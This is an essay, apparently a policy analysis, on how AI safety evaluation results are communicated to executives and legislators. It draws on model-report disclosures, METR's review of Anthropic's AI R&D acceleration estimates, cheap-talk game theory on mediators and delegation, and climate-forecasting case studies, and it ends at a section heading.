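AI developers usually publish a model report with each major release, describing the safety tests and their results. This report is the main evidence that most legislators and outside experts see. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a list of the details outsiders need to judge a chemical or biological test.

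Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one of the three companies, and seven were met by none. For example, no company gave a sample question, fully described how testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or said what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. No company came close to meeting 16 criteria on any single test. Google DeepMind met at most five of the 19 that applied to a given test, and Anthropic met at most 11 of 23.

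Some of the omissions change what a reader would believe. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models, and a reader could see that the new one scored somewhat higher. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. "Somewhat better than our last model" and "about as good as an expert, or better" describe the same scores. (On one of the six tests the experts had faced a harder version, so that comparison is rough.)

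OpenAI's report shows how much a result can depend on the form of the question. One test of virology troubleshooting has an easier version, in which the model picks a single correct answer, and a harder one, in which it has to find all the correct answers. OpenAI used the easier version and reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation to use the harder one. Even so, a reader would have needed to know the test well to suspect that the easier version might have failed to detect an improvement.

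The three reports are now well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed of their time. Some companies had published no report for their leading models. The comparison covers only what the public could read, so OpenAI's executives may have known about the two versions of the virology test. McCaslin had also led the work on the STREAM standard, and the companies wrote their reports before it existed. Still, most of the missing details would have taken a sentence or two to include. A legislator's adviser who knew what to ask could have asked the testers for them in a short meeting.

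### Just under two

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave different impressions of the same estimate. The company tracks how much AI is speeding up its own research, because models that help build their successors might improve faster than people can check them. Its warning threshold was progress twice as fast as before AI began to help. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before.

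*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

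Nothing published was false, since 1.97 is less than two. But no one can measure the speed of research to within a few per cent, so the estimate couldn't show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Thresholds make it very easy to lose this uncertainty, because the evaluator has a range but the policy requires a yes or a no, and readers can't tell a "no" that was nearly a "yes" from any other "no".

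In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to give people time to prepare before the risk is high, so it matters if readers wrongly think it is still some way off. METR could point out the problem only because it had seen the private version.

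METR had found a smaller error in the February report, whose reasoning it had judged inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of a model, and its summary counted one missing response as a negative answer. One response can matter in a small survey, and nobody could have spotted the error from the summary. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence such as its own tests of the model. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's summary would have reached the right conclusion without adequate grounds for it.

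### When the evaluator can't show the evidence

METR published its review alongside a larger study of its own. For that study, it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

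A summary could have left out a lot of uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help. A careless reader could have picked out a much larger number from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, in which Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people can work much faster without the company's models improving at nearly the same rate.

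On the day of publication, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the result in one sentence, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary is reasonable for a news site, but it omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. METR considers it unclear how far the result applies to messier work.

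Those readers could at least look up the range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outside readers could not see it. The evaluators were free to share their broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because they might help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and added that the details were commercially sensitive.

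The first reason is serious, because if the danger is that AI research is speeding up, publishing a description of how one company sped up its research could make the danger worse. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much of the redaction was necessary for safety. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

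This is uncertainty absorption by agreement, and METR handled it better than most summarisers do. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so its readers know roughly where the gaps are. Readers of the August risk report couldn't tell that "not yet by a factor of 2" stood for an estimate just below two. METR's readers still can't weigh the missing evidence themselves. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

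Direct briefing would help a minister or legislator here only if METR were free to discuss the redacted material. Anthropic's concern about competitors is a reason not to publish that material, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a few officials in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary for getting any report, but argued that members of Congress should want the full text and should subpoena Anthropic for it.

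## Can an intermediary make a report more informative?

Intermediaries lose information, but evaluators don't always convey everything they know, even when they report directly. An evaluator who wants stricter safeguards than the chief executive does has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and a chief executive who suspects this will discount the report. Economists call such advice "cheap talk", because the expert can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) worked out how much of it a sensible listener can believe. Later economists showed that the listener can sometimes learn more when a third party garbles the message.

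### Why the expert has to be vague

In the standard version of the model, the expert knows a number θ, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For AI evaluation, θ can stand for how dangerous a new system is. The executive doesn't know θ and has to choose how strict the safeguards should be, y, on the same scale. The executive wants y = θ and loses (y − θ)². The evaluator wants y = θ + b and loses (y − θ − b)², where b is the evaluator's bias, which both of them know. With b = 0.1, the evaluator wants safeguards a tenth of the scale stricter than the executive would choose for the same danger. (For an in-house team that is keen to launch, b is negative and the results are a mirror image.)

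The executive can't believe an exact figure. If "0.5" led to safeguards of 0.5, an evaluator who had found 0.5 would report 0.6.

A rougher statement can be believable. Suppose the evaluator says only which of N intervals θ lies in, and the executive responds with the midpoint of that interval. The evaluator has no reason to lie as long as, at each boundary between two intervals, the responses on either side are equally attractive. So at a boundary θᵢ, the evaluator's ideal response, θᵢ + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

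$$\theta_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\theta_{i-1}+\theta_i}{2} + \frac{\theta_i+\theta_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

which rearranges to

$$\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i = (\theta_i-\theta_{i-1}) + 4b$$

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The evaluator can be fairly precise about low danger but has to be vague about high danger, since "high" is what a cautious evaluator would like to say anyway. If the lowest interval has length ℓ, the N lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N−1)b, and that total must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive,

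$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

At b = 0.01 the evaluator can use up to seven different messages. At b = 0.1 there are only two, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the executive responds with 0.15 or 0.65. From b = 0.25 upwards, a single message from the evaluator gives the executive no useful information.

An interval of length L leaves an average squared error of L²/12, and θ falls in that interval with probability L. Adding up L³/12 over all N intervals gives the executive's expected loss:

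$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}$$

The first term is the loss from having only N messages, and the second is the loss from the intervals being unequal. Without a report, the executive would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12, or 0.0833, on average. At b = 0.1, the two messages cut that to 0.0308, so even a biased evaluator removes nearly two-thirds of the loss. At b = 0.3, the loss stays at 0.0833. These figures assume that the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium. There is always also an equilibrium in which the evaluator's messages carry no information and the executive ignores them.

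### How noise can make an expert more candid

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, added a neutral mediator. The evaluator reports privately to the mediator, who recommends a response by a rule that everyone knows in advance. The executive is free to ignore the recommendation. They proved that no such rule can bring the executive's loss below

$$\frac{b(1-b)}{3}$$

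and that some rule achieves this whenever b is less than 1/2. Above that, the mediator can't help. The evaluator gains too, because under either direct or mediated talk the evaluator's expected loss is the executive's plus b².

A mediator who only relayed or censored the report would add nothing, since the evaluator could do the same alone. The mediator has to randomise, and the case of b = 0.3 shows why this works. By Goltsman and colleagues' formulas, the mediator treats a report as "low" if it is below about 0.13 and "high" otherwise. After a low report, the mediator recommends safeguards of 0.30. After a high one, the mediator recommends 0.57 about 87% of the time and 0.30 otherwise. An executive who hears "0.30" can't tell whether the evaluator reported low danger or the mediator randomly chose the lower recommendation after a high report. The two are about equally likely, and the average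 danger across both is exactly 0.30, so the executive can't do better than follow the recommendation.

Suppose the true danger is 0.05 and the evaluator wants safeguards of 0.35. Without the mediator, an executive who believed the danger was below 0.13 would choose safeguards of 0.07. The evaluator would prefer 0.57 and would lie to get it. With the mediator, an honest report leads to safeguards of 0.30, close to the evaluator's preferred 0.35. The mediator's noise distorts some high reports but makes the low ones believable, and the executive's loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0700.

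*Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024) traces a similar idea to a 1965 survey method. People roll a die in private, and the number determines whether they answer an embarrassing question or a different one. A "yes" then proves little about any one person, so people have less reason to lie, but researchers can still estimate how common the behaviour is. The paper also describes an experiment on whistleblowing in which a neutral mediator helped information get through. Similarly, staff at an AI company who fear for their jobs might say more to a committee that didn't reveal who said what.

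When the evaluator's bias is small, a mediator helps very little. At b = 0.1, the best mediator reduces the loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) reached the same figure with an unreliable channel that replaces one message in 126 with a random one. They showed that the noise lets the evaluator use three believable messages instead of two, which by itself would cut the loss to 0.0280. The replaced messages raise that to 0.0285, and the executive's inability to tell which messages are errors raises it further, to 0.0300.

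### A second round of talk

A direct briefing is usually a conversation, and two rounds of direct talk do as well as the best mediator when b is 1/8 or less. Goltsman and colleagues showed this using a scheme by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan.

At b = 0.1, the evaluator first says whether the danger is above or below 0.2. If it is below, the executive chooses 0.1. If it is above, the conversation ends there with probability 4/9, and the executive chooses 0.6. Otherwise the evaluator then says whether the danger is above 0.4, and the executive chooses 0.3 or 0.7. An evaluator who found a danger of 0.15 would prefer 0.3 to 0.1, but claiming that the danger is above 0.2 would risk 0.6, so the evaluator tells the truth. The executive's expected loss is again 0.0300.

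The result that direct talk conveys nothing at b = 0.3 holds only if the talk consists of one message. Longer conversations can be informative for b up to at least 0.35. But when b is between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the best mediator. In this model, then, the case for an intermediary is strongest when the evaluator and the executive disagree moderately, and there is little reason to use one when they nearly agree.

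Nobody uses a lottery that neither side controls to decide whether a briefing continues. The result shows that a conversation could do as well as a mediator, but an ordinary question-and-answer session may not.

### Intermediaries with aims of their own

Heads of safety and civil servants have their own views about what should happen, and they don't randomise by a published rule. This needn't matter, because Ivanov (2010) proved in *Communication via a strategic mediator* that for any bias there is a self-interested mediator who serves the decision maker as well as the best neutral one.

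According to the formulas in *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011), the ideal intermediary for an evaluator with a bias of 0.3 is a manager who wants safeguards about 0.13 weaker than the executive does. When the evaluator reports high danger, the manager expects the danger to average 0.57 and would like a response of 0.43. That is halfway between 0.30 and 0.57, so the manager is equally happy to recommend either. If the manager recommends the lower one 13% of the time, the result is exactly the same as with the neutral mediator.

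So a worried evaluator could inform the executive better by reporting through a manager who is keen to launch than by sending a single direct message. But at b = 0.3, this works only if the manager's bias in the opposite direction is between about 0.07 and 0.20. A manager who shared the executive's aims exactly would pass on everything, and the evaluator, knowing this, would go back to exaggerating. Using a different model, *Mediated Persuasion* (Kosenko, 2020) similarly finds that the listener gains from a mediator who wants to reveal more than the sender does, but not everything.

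It also seems odd to expect a manager to randomise at just the right rate, but Ambrus and colleagues reply that a little uncertainty about the manager's aims has the same effect. If some managers would always recommend 0.30 and others 0.57, the recommendation looks random to anyone who doesn't know which kind of manager they are dealing with.

In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) found that when nobody randomises, a chain of intermediaries can't improve on direct talk, whatever order they come in. At b = 0.1, an intermediary whose own bias is less than 0.25 in either direction will pass on the evaluator's two messages unchanged. An intermediary with a stronger bias would always want to pass on the same message, so the executive would learn nothing.

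A second channel can fix this. In an example from the 2011 appendix, two intermediaries each have a bias of 0.8, and either one alone would block the evaluator's report. If the evaluator reports to both at once, and the executive responds to any disagreement between them by choosing 0, which both strongly dislike, neither gains by changing the message and both pass it on faithfully. A real executive is unlikely to treat two conflicting warnings as proof of safety. A milder version is realistic, though, because an intermediary who knows that the same finding is arriving by another route has less to gain from altering it.

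Real hierarchies also combine reports from many people, each of whom knows only part of the picture. In *Designing Communication Hierarchies*, Migrow (2018) found that a manager who designs the reporting lines should group employees with similar biases. This is a reason for sending evaluators' findings up through other evaluators before anyone on the product side handles them.

### Letting the evaluator decide

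In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) asked whether the decision maker should hand the decision to the evaluator. The evaluator would then choose y = θ + b, and the decision maker would lose b². At b = 0.1, this loss is 0.01, a third of the loss with the best mediator.

In this version of the model, delegation beats any single informative message. With two possible messages, the executive's loss is b² + 1/48, which is more than b², and with more possible messages the bias term alone exceeds b². But at b = 0.3, the loss from delegation is 0.0900, so the executive would do better to ignore the evaluator and choose 0.5. A neutral mediator does better than delegation when b is above 1/4. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* makes the related argument that a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one can do better by listening than by delegating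 if the senior official's bias runs the opposite way.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision maker worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. Chief executives of AI companies are unlikely to give up their veto, but they could give evaluators part of the decision by committing in advance to particular safeguards for particular results.

Goltsman and colleagues worked out the best binding rule, which they call arbitration. For b up to 1/2, the rule lets the evaluator choose any response up to a cap of 1 − b. The executive then loses b² − 4b³/3, which is 0.0087 at b = 0.1 and 0.0540 at b = 0.3. The cap rules out the most excessive precautions, so it matters more when the bias is large.

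A safety framework usually has a few levels of safeguards, not a continuous scale, but in this model even two levels do well. At b = 0.3, if the executive commits to offering only levels 0.34 and 0.66 and lets the evaluator's report determine which one applies, the evaluator will choose the lower level when the danger is below 0.2, and the executive's expected loss is 0.0577. At b = 0.1, the best two levels are 0.26 and 0.74, and the expected loss is 0.0257. Both losses are lower than the best mediator can achieve.

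| Arrangement | Executive's loss at b = 0.1 | Executive's loss at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| One direct message | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Best conversation of limited length | 0.0300 | More than 0.0700 |
| Best neutral mediator | 0.0300 | 0.0700 |
| Two levels fixed in advance | 0.0257 | 0.0577 |
| Evaluator decides freely | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| Evaluator decides, up to a cap | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |

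The two-level rule works only if the executive can't abandon it after seeing the evaluator's choice. At b = 0.3, an evaluator who chooses the lower level reveals that the danger is below 0.2, or 0.1 on average. The executive would then prefer safeguards of 0.1 to the promised 0.34. If evaluators expect the executive to break the promise, they will choose the higher level too often, and the rule becomes cheap talk again. The thresholds in current safety frameworks are only partly binding. OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the advisory group, and Anthropic has revised its framework repeatedly, though often only in part. Some of those revisions may have been improvements, since a rule fixed in advance can be wrong about a danger nobody had thought of. But whenever a company changes a threshold, evaluators have less reason to trust that the next one will hold.

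### How well does the model fit AI evaluation?

Crawford and Sobel assumed that the listener can't check anything, but AI evaluators can often show evidence such as transcripts, scores and test questions. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which experts can withhold information but can't lie. In those models, withholding often fails. A cautious evaluator with proof of serious danger will show it, so the executive will take silence to mean that the danger is lower. An evaluator with proof of moderate danger then has a reason to show it too. The same reasoning applies to each lower level of danger, so almost nothing stays hidden. An executive who can ask for the transcripts therefore doesn't need a mediator to add noise, which would do damage.

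This argument fails if evaluators have another reason for silence. When a contract or security rule prevents METR from showing something, a reader can't infer much from its absence. Evidence also can't verify everything an evaluator reports. An executive can check that a system solved 60 of 100 tasks, but not whether the evaluator honestly believes this makes an attack likely. The cheap-talk model fits that judgement much better than the score.

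The executive may not know the evaluator's bias either, and this uncertainty can help an honest expert. Blume, Board and Kawamura describe a variant by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which an expert who shares the listener's aims can report low values exactly. The listener can believe these reports because an expert with an upward bias has little reason to falsely report a low value. A reassuring report from an evaluator with a reputation for raising alarms is credible for much the same reason.

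Theoretical work is divided on whether asking more evaluators is a remedy for bias. Ambrus and a co-author found that a decision maker who consults several experts can do better than by delegating to any one of them, if the range of possible situations is large enough. Thordal-Le Quement studied experts whose bias the listener can't see, and who know that the listener may stop asking at any time. A biased expert then imitates an unbiased one to discourage a second opinion, and the listener can end up worse off when more experts are available or when the experts are more trustworthy. Picking better evaluators may not help either, since *Advice and Competence* (2025) argues that in many circumstances more competent advisers give less informative advice. A company could avoid the problem Thordal-Le Quement describes by deciding in advance how many evaluators it will consult.

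When a developer commissions an evaluation, outsiders may suspect that it told the evaluator what to find. The economist Eric Rasmusen showed that a biased party that uses an intermediary to gather and convey information does best when it can't secretly pass its bias on to the intermediary. By this reasoning, Anthropic gains credibility when it gives up a veto over METR's conclusions.

The model also covers only a single decision. An evaluator who briefs the same executive every quarter has a reputation to protect, and one false alarm may greatly reduce their influence later. But reputation discourages exaggeration best when the listener eventually finds out who was right. If an evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and nothing happens, the executive learns almost nothing about whether the estimate was exaggerated.

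Finally, real people may not reason as the theory requires. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) tested a simple case in the laboratory. One player learned which of two equally likely states was true and sent one of two messages to another player, who chose one of three actions. In the mediated games, a computer passed on one message faithfully and, half the time, scrambled the other. As predicted, senders mostly settled on uninformative messages when communicating directly and informative ones when using the mediator. Players earned moderately more with mediation.

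The listeners, however, read too much into the messages. They could have averaged 95 points a round by ignoring the messages and always choosing the same safe action. Perfect play with the mediator would have raised that to 100. They actually averaged less than 95 with the mediator and less than 90 without one, even though they knew exactly how the computer scrambled the messages. A minister who reads a civil servant's summary doesn't know how the civil servant filters bad news, so the minister is much less likely to correct for it properly.

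## What happened when climate forecasters worked directly with forecast users?

Climate services are forecasts and other climate information that specialists prepare to help people make decisions, such as how much water to keep in a reservoir. Many use seasonal forecasts, which estimate months ahead whether a region's rainy season will be wetter or drier than usual. These forecasts are possible partly because of El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific every few years that shifts rainfall around the world and often brings drought to northeast Brazil and southern Africa.

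Seasonal forecasters have much the same problem as AI evaluators. They produce probabilities, but their users want to know what to do. Since the 1990s some forecasters have tried working directly with farmers, water managers and ministers, and researchers have followed what happened over several seasons.

### Forecasts on the loading dock

In 2006 David Cash, Jonathan Borck and Anthony Patt compared forecasting for the Pacific islands with forecasting for southern Africa. They criticised the "loading dock" approach, in which scientists decide for themselves what to produce, then leave the forecast for anyone who wants to collect it. A good forecast can go unused this way because nobody asked the users what they needed to know, or by when.

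In the Brazilian state of Ceará, water managers made their main reservoir decisions by August, but the state's forecasters didn't have a seasonal forecast ready until December, according to Lemos, Nelson and colleagues in *The social and policy implications of seasonal forecasting*. A more accurate forecast in December would not have helped the managers. For years the forecasters thought their job was to improve the forecast and that such difficulties were outside it.

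Staff from a forecasting centre in Hawaii briefed Pacific island governments in person before the El Niño drought of 1997–98. Several set up drought task forces while there was still time to repair water systems and warn the public.

Cash and a larger group of colleagues had argued in 2003 that information is likely to influence decisions only if the people concerned regard it as credible, salient and legitimate. Credibility means they find the evidence and reasoning technically sound. Salience means the information bears on a decision they face, in time to affect it. Legitimacy means they think the process was fair and took account of their interests and values. Efforts to improve one can damage another. For example, if forecasters let a large irrigation company choose which questions they study, the answers will be more salient to the company, but small farmers may doubt that the work is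 fair.

All three conditions concern what the audience thinks, so they are much better at predicting whether people will use a forecast than whether it is accurate. A persuasive forecaster with a bad model could meet all of them for a while. Cash and his colleagues also drew the conditions from case studies, where it is easy to decide after a failure which condition was missing.

### Organisations with a foot on each side

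Many attempts to move away from the loading-dock approach use a boundary organisation, a body that works between scientists and decision makers and is accountable to both. A good one spends more time bringing the two sides together than condensing reports. The political scientist David Guston developed the idea around 2000.

The best-known examples in climate services are the teams of the Regional Integrated Sciences and Assessments (RISA) programme, which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration began in the mid-1990s and has since renamed. Each team is based mainly at universities and serves one region, where its researchers get to know water managers, farmers and planners and work with them for years.

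RISA teams aim for co-production, in which researchers and users jointly decide what to study and how to present it, and sometimes write the results together. In 2000 the team for Arizona and New Mexico began holding workshops for climate scientists and wildfire managers before the fire season. These grew into national meetings where both groups together wrote an outlook for the coming season, which fire agencies could use to decide where to station crews and aircraft.

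Fire managers who help write a forecast have good reasons to want it right, because an outlook that is too low may leave them short of crews and one that is too high wastes money. An AI developer that helped write its own risk assessment would have a much stronger interest in understating the risk than in overstating it.

### Workshops in Zimbabwe

The best-known test of direct contact with farmers comes from Zimbabwe, where farmers had reason to be suspicious of forecasts. Patt writes in *Evaluating the value of seasonal climate forecasts for subsistence farmers* that events after the 1997–98 season suggested that one forecast people saw as wrong could reduce their trust for years.

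*Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers* (Patt, Suarez and Gwata, 2005) studied whether short workshops made farmers more likely to use seasonal forecasts, and whether farmers who used them had better harvests. At the workshops, held in several villages before planting, the organisers explained the government's rainfall forecast and why it was uncertain, then discussed how farmers might plant in response. According to Raloff, who covered the study for *Science News*, the organisers chose a random cross-section of the villages' subsistence farmers for the workshops. Other farmers heard the forecast in less interactive ways, such as on the radio.

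Farmers who had attended a workshop were significantly more likely to say they had changed their planting because of the forecast. Farmers who said they had used the forecast also did better, compared with their own past harvests, than those who hadn't, by about 9% over the two seasons from 2002 to 2004 and about 19% in the second season.

Random selection makes it more likely that the workshops themselves increased use, although some invited farmers may not have come, and some may have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The harvest result is weaker because nobody randomly assigned farmers to act on a forecast, and farmers who acted on one may have had more seed, money or skill. Comparing each farmer with their own past harvests removes advantages that stay the same from year to year, but not new ones. For example, a new loan might have helped a farmer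 both change crops and buy fertiliser.

The study also can't show which parts of the workshops mattered most. Farmers met the experts, heard about the uncertainty and got practical advice on planting. An AI evaluator who explained a test result to a minister but declined to discuss the options might have less effect than the workshops did. Still, both groups of farmers had the same government forecast, so the workshops seem to have increased uptake without a better forecast.

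One successful project didn't change how most Zimbabweans got their forecasts. *Accessing seasonal weather forecasts and drought prediction information for rural households* (Grey, 2019) reports a survey of 217 households in Chirumhanzu district. Most had access to seasonal forecasts, and almost half of respondents got them by radio. Some found the forecasts unreliable or hard to understand, and some relied on traditional signs instead.

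### How Ceará's forecasters got the blame

Before each rainy season in the 1990s, managers from FUNCEME, Ceará's state meteorological agency, usually met privately with the governor and department heads to brief them on the forecast before the public heard it. The governor also had a terminal in his office linked to the agency's computers.

The agency's reputation rested partly on the drought of 1992. The governor had toured the countryside vouching for the forecast, and an article published in 1995 credited the state's early response with saving much of the harvest. According to the article, grain production was 80% of average in 1992, compared with 15% in the drought of 1987, when there was no forecast. When Lemos, Nelson and colleagues tried to reproduce these figures from official data, they got 61% for 1992 and 36% for 1987. That reduces the gap from 65 percentage points to 25, and some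 of the remaining gap may be due to when and where the rain fell.

FUNCEME then forecast that the drought would end in 1993, but that year was one of the driest on record. FUNCEME's president left soon afterwards.

By then the state was using the agency's work to decide when to give poor farmers seed. Under a programme called Hora de Plantar ("time to plant"), the rural development department released improved seed in each municipality once a FUNCEME model showed the soil could withstand at least 11 days without rain. The model didn't use the seasonal forecast, but farmers widely believed the forecast controlled the release of seed. The forecast did affect their credit, because the Bank of Brazil lent less to subsistence farmers when the agency predicted a poor season.

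This resembled the thresholds in AI safety frameworks, but its measurements were too crude for the decision. One rain gauge in the main town represented a whole municipality, even though rainfall in the region varies greatly over short distances. The department was also making a choice that farmers thought was theirs. One farmer told the researchers that he might lose the crop if he planted, but he knew he would have nothing to eat if he didn't.

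In 1997 FUNCEME forecast below-average rain, unevenly spread across the state and the season. Rain fell early in many places, and people said the forecast was wrong. The government had promised to distribute all the seed by 18 January, but distribution began in late February and didn't reach some municipalities until April. By mid-season the rain had stopped, as FUNCEME had warned, but most people still remembered the forecast as a failure.

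The rural development department decided when to release the seed, but it could say FUNCEME "had not declared winter yet". Bank managers and agricultural advisers admitted to the researchers they had cited the forecast when refusing farmers credit or seed. In the town of Tauá, farmers whose bank had refused them loans carried a coffin with FUNCEME's name on it into the central square. At hearings in the state legislature, some legislators questioned whether the agency should exist, and one proposed banning it from publishing forecasts.

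In a survey of 484 households, 75% knew of FUNCEME's work but only 6% believed its forecasts. Some farmers said they expected the opposite of whatever it predicted.

The agency's closeness to government doesn't explain all of this. Lemos, Finan and colleagues (2002), in *The use of seasonal climate forecasting in policymaking*, concluded that the forecasts weren't accurate enough for the decisions that farmers and policymakers had to make. They also found that people had misunderstood the forecasts and manipulated them for political purposes. FUNCEME had made matters worse by publicly declaring its science superior to the predictions of "rain prophets", local people who predict the season from signs in nature. Farm labour leaders said that many of the agency's technicians came from southern Brazil and didn't understand the northeast. In Cash's terms, the agency had lost legitimacy as well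 as credibility. Even a perfect forecast would have been of little use to the poorest farmers. Farmers with irrigation could change their crops and large ranchers could perhaps move their cattle, but poor families had no such alternatives.

Even so, direct access to ministers didn't protect FUNCEME, and made it a useful scapegoat. The agency could tell the department that its forecast was only a probability, but it couldn't control what officials told farmers waiting for seed. An AI evaluator could end up in the same position if a company releases a model and says the evaluator's tests justified the release. If the model then causes harm, the public may blame the evaluator for the company's decision.

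### The same data, a different department

Another part of Ceará's government used FUNCEME's data with much better results. During droughts, the state's civil defence agency hands out food, water and temporary jobs. Local politicians had traditionally traded these for votes, and landowners got relief workers to build dams on their property. In 1997 the agency began ranking municipalities by need, using data on rainfall, run-off, vegetation, crop losses and social unrest, most of it from FUNCEME. Local committees with community representatives decided which families were worst off.

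When a mayor demanded help that his town didn't qualify for, officials could show him the maps and satellite pictures. One official said that once he showed politicians the numbers, "it is not I anymore saying 'No'".

Rural development and civil defence both used science to deflect political pressure, and both worked closely with the scientists. But the civil defence ranking depended on how much rain had already fallen, with the forecast only as background, so no later storm could discredit it. The committees also gave the affected communities a say in the decision, while farmers had none in the planting calendar. This suggests that AI evaluators can more safely let a result trigger a decision automatically when they have directly observed it, as with a working attack on a model's safeguards. An estimate of how much harm the attack might cause is more like a seasonal forecast.

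The state later cut the link between the forecast and farmers' access to seed and credit. FUNCEME began training agricultural advisers to explain its forecasts and encouraged its scientists to travel around the countryside. But closer contact couldn't solve the problem of scale. CASTAC's *Making Forecasts Work*, a later account of the agency, describes people across the state who still say the forecasts are wrong. One woman said a forecast might work in another municipality but not in hers.

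### Who hears first in Peru

Even accurate forecasts can harm people who don't get them or can't act on them. Peru's fishery, one of the world's largest, depends on anchoveta, a small fish that companies process into fishmeal. When El Niño warms the coastal water, the catch collapses. Forecasters gave some warning of the 1997–98 El Niño, one of the strongest on record.

Broad, Pfaff and Glantz (2002), in *Effective & Equitable Dissemination of Seasonal-to-Interannual Climate Forecasts*, examined who used the forecasts in the fishery. They found that people differed in their access to the forecasts and their ability to understand them, and that some reactions to the forecasts were unintended. In 1999, they had pointed out that a forecast of poor fishing gives managers a reason to lay off workers earlier than they otherwise would, so the company saves money and the workers lose wages.

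That was a success if the only measure is whether the forecast changed decisions. Broad and colleagues argued that forecasters should decide whose welfare counts, such as that of workers, companies, consumers, other regions or future generations, before choosing how to release the information. Publishing a forecast to everyone at once may still be unfair if only large companies have staff who can interpret it.

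AI evaluators face a similar choice about whether to brief a developer first. An early briefing can benefit everyone if the developer needs time to fix a dangerous weakness before attackers learn of it. But executives can also use that time to prepare a defence of the release before regulators and customers have seen the results. The longer the developer has the results before others do, the more the evaluator needs a reason beyond the developer's convenience.

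### Reaching more people than one team can meet

Close contact takes a lot of time. In 1997 Ceará's seed programme aimed to supply 130,000 small farmers. To offer each of them a place in a workshop of 50, forecasters would have had to run 2,600 workshops before the rains. The RISA teams have a similar difficulty on a smaller scale, because relationships take years to build and the people who build them may move to other jobs.

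In 2014 Maria Carmen Lemos, who had led the research in Ceará, and several colleagues described one solution, "boundary chains", in which a team of climate specialists works with a few organisations that users already trust, and these organisations work with the users. For example, the RISA team for the Great Lakes worked through the Huron River Watershed Council, which already knew local officials in southeast Michigan. The council could rely on the specialists' expertise in climate models instead of developing its own, and the specialists didn't have to win over each town.

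Information can get lost at each link in a boundary chain, as it did when strangers passed on news about triclosan. The chain has some protection against this because people at each link can go back to the previous one with questions, and the specialists can train the next person instead of just sending a summary. But the specialists also depend on their partners, and may not find out if a local organisation plays down a warning to keep its members happy.

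AI evaluators need to reach far fewer people than climate forecasters do. A handful of chief executives and boards decide whether to release the most capable models, and a small team could meet all of them. Legislatures have hundreds of members who need only an occasional briefing, so a chain of trained advisers makes more sense for them than for the executives who control a release.

### Does co-production improve decisions?

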